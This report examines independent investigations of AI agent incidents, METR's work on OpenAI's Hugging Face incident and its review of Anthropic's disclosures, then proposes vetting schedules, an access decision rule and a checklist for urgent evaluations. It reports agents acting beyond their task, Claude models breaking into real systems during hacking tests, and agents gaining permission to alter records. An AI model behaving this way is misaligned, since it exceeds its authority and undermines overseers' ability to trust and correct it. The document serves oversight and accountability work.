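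Another difficulty was that GPT‑5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying about the other agents, but they could not rule it out. A second model from another company might have helped, but OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave its systems or run that model inside them.

The report's quotations therefore deserve more trust than its counts of how many agents had each motive. It quotes agents that admitted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and readers can judge those quotations directly. The counts come from an AI model's labels on 100 transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check those labels in detail.

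### Payment and publication

As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. Their private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked.

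The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and could not check its claims. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Charnock and colleagues likewise count the limits on access and staff as important weaknesses of the investigation. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during a few days in July, but the public can't learn from it whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

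### METR's proposal and the inquiry at Anthropic

METR's July proposal went much further than the work at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the worst in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already counted 44 incidents across the major developers.

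A full investigation would ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which parts of their training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's fixes would address those causes. To find out, investigators might have to reproduce the incident or retrain a model without some of its training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower first investigations, such as the OpenAI one, could give the public the basic facts sooner.

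Anthropic took longer to reach an agreement but offered more time. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced plans for a METR review. In September Anthropic said it had signed an agreement for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

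| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | 6 days on site | 8 weeks, extendable |
| Running the models involved | All of them | Only GPT‑5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| Transcripts | Complete | Selected at first, nearly complete on the third visit | Wide access, including to periods outside the incidents |
| Contact with staff | Interviews | 9 researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
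| Causes in training | Included | Excluded | Not stated |
| Source | The Decoder | Wijk and colleagues | Anthropic |

Having to hand over records gives a developer a reason to look through them again. In the Anthropic inquiry, this uncovered a fourth incident before METR had begun. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that an earlier search had missed, which contained an incident from January. The earlier search had used AI agents and covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million, examined the 9.2 million that looked suspicious more closely, and found no further cases as serious.

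Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe the real internet was part of a simulation. By September the company thought Claude had been biased towards this conclusion and had ignored strong evidence against it. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A hurried report can state with fair confidence which systems a model entered, but should be much more cautious about why the model entered them.

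METR had not listed a report on these incidents by 23 November. It had meanwhile finished an 11-week study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that study as separate from the hacking inquiry. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already work inside a company could respond faster to incidents, because they know its systems and have agreed terms. METR's experience suggests such evaluators also need spare staff, or they will have to drop other work.

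### How hospitals admit volunteers in a disaster

After an earthquake or a mass shooting, doctors and nurses may turn up at a hospital that has never employed them. The hospital normally spends weeks or months checking a doctor's training, licence and record, but in a declared emergency it can grant temporary permission to treat patients, known as disaster privileges.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has long required volunteers to show at least an official photo ID and one piece of professional evidence, such as a current licence, an ID card from another hospital, or confirmation from a staff member who knows them. An experienced colleague then watches them work, mentors them or reviews their patient records.

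The hospital must confirm the licence with the authority that issued it as soon as the immediate situation is under control, and in any case within 72 hours of the volunteer's arrival. If it can't, for example because communications are down, it must record why. Under the Commission's traditional rules, the hospital also had to decide within 72 hours whether the volunteer could continue, based on what the supervisors had seen. The Commission kept the 72-hour deadline for checking licences when it revised its emergency standards in 2022. It reorganised its hospital requirements again in January 2026, so anyone copying the details should check the current manual.

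American states also try to vet volunteer health workers before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, hospitals in New York could not use many volunteers because they had no quick way to verify their credentials. Congress then provided for state registers of health workers whose credentials officials confirm in advance.

A developer could do much the same. Once it had confirmed an evaluator's identity and had one solid piece of evidence, such as a past report that a former client vouches for, the evaluator could start low-risk work beside someone the developer already trusts. The developer would finish the remaining checks by a fixed time and suspend anyone whose checks were still incomplete, unless there was a good reason for the delay.

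### Where the comparison fails

A hospital can look up a doctor's licence in minutes, but AI evaluators have no equivalent licence, and reviewing a work sample takes longer. A 72-hour deadline may therefore be realistic for checking references but too short for a full background check.

A developer that supervises an outside evaluator may want a particular result, whereas a volunteer doctor and their supervisor both want the patient to recover. The developer's staff should therefore monitor how the evaluator handles secrets but not influence the choice of tests or the conclusions. An experienced member of the evaluator's own organisation can supervise the quality of the work.

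Developers should keep their most sensitive systems closed to outside evaluators until vetting is complete. A hospital can stop a dangerous volunteer after the first mistake, but if an evaluator leaks a copy of a model, the developer can't get it back.

A developer can also postpone a launch if the paperwork isn't ready, whereas a hospital in a disaster has to treat patients anyway. An investigation after an incident is more like a real emergency, because evidence can disappear. In the Hugging Face case, automatic resets had erased some of the agents' activity, and by 19 July agents had the permissions to alter some records.

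### A schedule for 21 days

The following illustrative schedule assumes that a developer has a checkpoint ready 21 days before launch, and that the contract takes eight days, vetting takes five and technical set-up takes three.

| Order of work | Days before testing starts | Days left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, then vetting, then set-up | 16 | 5 |
| Contract and vetting at the same time, then set-up | 11 | 10 |
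| Contract and vetting finished before the 21 days begin | 3 | 18 |

Running the contract and vetting in parallel doubles the time left for testing and has little downside beyond some wasted legal work if a candidate fails the checks. Finishing both in advance more than triples the testing time. At 60 runs a day, 18 days allow 1,080 runs, while 5 days allow only 300. If the model never fails in those runs, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.28% for 1,080 runs and 1% for 300.

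An evaluator with five days may have less than that for testing, because the evaluator also has to write up the results and the developer has to check them for secrets. In the Hugging Face investigation, the last two rounds of redactions and the team's revisions between them lasted from 19 to 24 August. An evaluator with so little time should report the main findings to the developer before the release decision and publish the full report later.

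Contracts signed in advance can leave the model's name, the dates and the exact systems to be added later in a one-page annex. Vetting done in advance needs an update, since an evaluator may have changed jobs or taken on a new client. Confirming a few recent changes takes hours, compared with five days for a first check in this example.

### Deciding which checks can wait

Sometimes an evaluator will be ready to start before every check is finished. The developer then has to compare the damage that an unsuitable person might do with the testing time it would lose by waiting. It should complete a check first if

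(p₀ − p₁) × L > d × V

Here p₀ is the chance that the evaluator is unsuitable before the check, and p₁ is the chance after they pass it. L is the loss an unsuitable evaluator could cause, d is the delay in days, and V is the value of a day of testing. L and V must be in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars. The left side is the expected loss the check prevents, and the right side is the value of the testing that would be lost to the delay.

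Suppose the check lowers the chance that an evaluator is unsuitable from 2% to 0.5%. It takes five days, and each day of testing is worth 4 units, so d × V = 20.

- With limited access, such as a product with its safeguards on, L might be 100. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × 100 = 1.5, which is less than 20, so the evaluator should start.
- With access to the model's weights, L might be 10,000. The check then prevents an expected loss of 150, so the developer should complete it first.

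The two sides are equal when L is about 1,333. A developer can often bring the loss below this level by changing the evaluator's access. If the evaluator could use the weights only under supervision on the developer's machines, and could not copy them, L might fall from 10,000 to 1,000. The check would then prevent an expected loss of 15, and the evaluator could start.

The rule also explains why staged access saves time. The evaluator does useful work at each stage while the developer completes the checks for the next one, so waiting costs less. For the biology evaluation, the stages might look like this:

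| Stage | What the evaluators can use | What they can do | Checks to finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models already on the market, and harmless documents | Write questions, build the scoring software and practise scoring | Identity, conflicts of interest, confidentiality and publication terms |
| 2 | The new checkpoint with safeguards on, through personal accounts with spending limits | Test the product as a customer would get it | References, legal restrictions and the security of the evaluators' devices |
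| 3 | A helpful-only version on a system that blocks copying | Find out what the model knows | Background check and rules for dangerous answers |
| 4 | Full internals on the developer's own machines, with permission to retrain | Find out what a thief could teach the model | All remaining checks, and a plan for supervision |

Each new stage should open automatically once its checks are complete. If a manager has to approve it again, the developer can slow down an evaluator whose early results it dislikes.

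### What the rule can't settle

Nobody knows p₀ or p₁ precisely, because there are few documented cases of evaluators misusing their access. In the earlier vetting example, 2 of 1,000 applicants intended harm and the background check caught half of them, so p₀ − p₁ was about 0.1%. With weights worth 10,000, the check would prevent an expected loss of only 10, and under the rule the developer would hand over the weights immediately. The present example uses a higher figure, 2%, partly because unsuitable people include careless ones as well as thieves, but that figure is still a guess.

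A range for p₀ − p₁ shows the uncertainty better than a single number. If the range is 0.2% to 5%, limited access with L = 100 makes L(p₀ − p₁) between 0.2 and 5, so starting is right across the whole range. With L = 1,000, the product is between 2 and 50, and the rule doesn't settle the choice. With L = 10,000, it is between 20 and 500, so checking first is at least as good across the whole range. The rule is therefore most useful for identifying the easy cases. In uncertain cases, the developer should reduce the access until the answer is clear.

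The value of a day also depends on the length of the testing window. At 60 runs a day, going from 5 to 10 days of testing halves the upper bound on the failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Going from 13 to 18 days only lowers it from about 0.38% to 0.28%. A five-day check is therefore easier to justify in a long window than in a short one, and V should reflect how much time is left.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A company might survive a hundred small leaks but not the theft of its best model, even if the expected losses were equal. Where a loss is irreversible and could harm people outside the company, the developer should finish the check whatever the formula gives. Legal requirements also apply regardless of the formula, so if export controls forbid someone's access, the developer can't lawfully grant it, however valuable a day of testing would be.

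The developer's own interests can also distort the numbers. Stolen weights would hurt the company directly, but much of the benefit of a good evaluation goes to the public. A company left to itself will therefore probably set L too high and V too low, and delay evaluators more than it should. It might do the reverse for a friendly firm it wants to bring in quickly. Setting the values for each kind of access before anyone has proposed an evaluator makes it harder to bias them in either direction.

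### A checklist for urgent engagements

**Before there is a deadline**

1. Sign framework contracts with several organisations whose skills differ, and leave the details of each model for an annex.
2. Complete the slow checks, and update each evaluator's file at least once a year.
3. Agree on a rota of people who can start within a day or two, and pay them for being available. American air accident investigators work in a similar way, with a team on call around the clock.
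4. Decide which logs and checkpoints to keep after an incident, and who can release them. Store copies where AI agents can't change them.
5. Rehearse with a test account. The rehearsal should include the request limit and any filters that might block the evaluators' own analysis.

**On the first day, without exception**

6. Confirm each person's identity and give them a personal login.
7. Get a signed declaration of conflicts of interest that covers current clients, investments, job offers and earlier work on the same model. An evaluator with a conflict may still be useful, but readers need to know about it.
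8. Settle the publication terms in writing, including what the developer may redact, by when, and whether the evaluator may describe the effect. The evaluator has the most bargaining power before starting work. Once there is an embarrassing finding, the developer has a reason to ask for stricter terms.

**While the work is under way**

9. Open low-risk systems at once and the others as the checks for each stage finish. Set a deadline for every deferred check, and suspend access if it passes without a documented reason.
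10. Test the completeness of the data early. The investigators at OpenAI needed only 100 messages to discover that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.
11. Reserve time for a second visit. The contract should give the evaluator a right to return if important data arrive late, so that an extension doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.
12. Have people check a random sample of any analysis by AI agents, including cases in which the agents found nothing.

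**In the published report**

13. State how many days the evaluators had access, how many they actually worked, and which data came late.
14. List the checks that were unfinished when work began, when each was completed, and what the evaluators could reach in the meantime. Personal details can stay private.
15. Name the questions and tests that the evaluators dropped for lack of time, and the parts of the analysis that no person checked.
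16. Put the main limits at the top. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, begin by saying that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that the company could have vetoed its publication. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same during its review. A notice like this takes a reader less than a minute, and an evaluator can write most of it on the first day.
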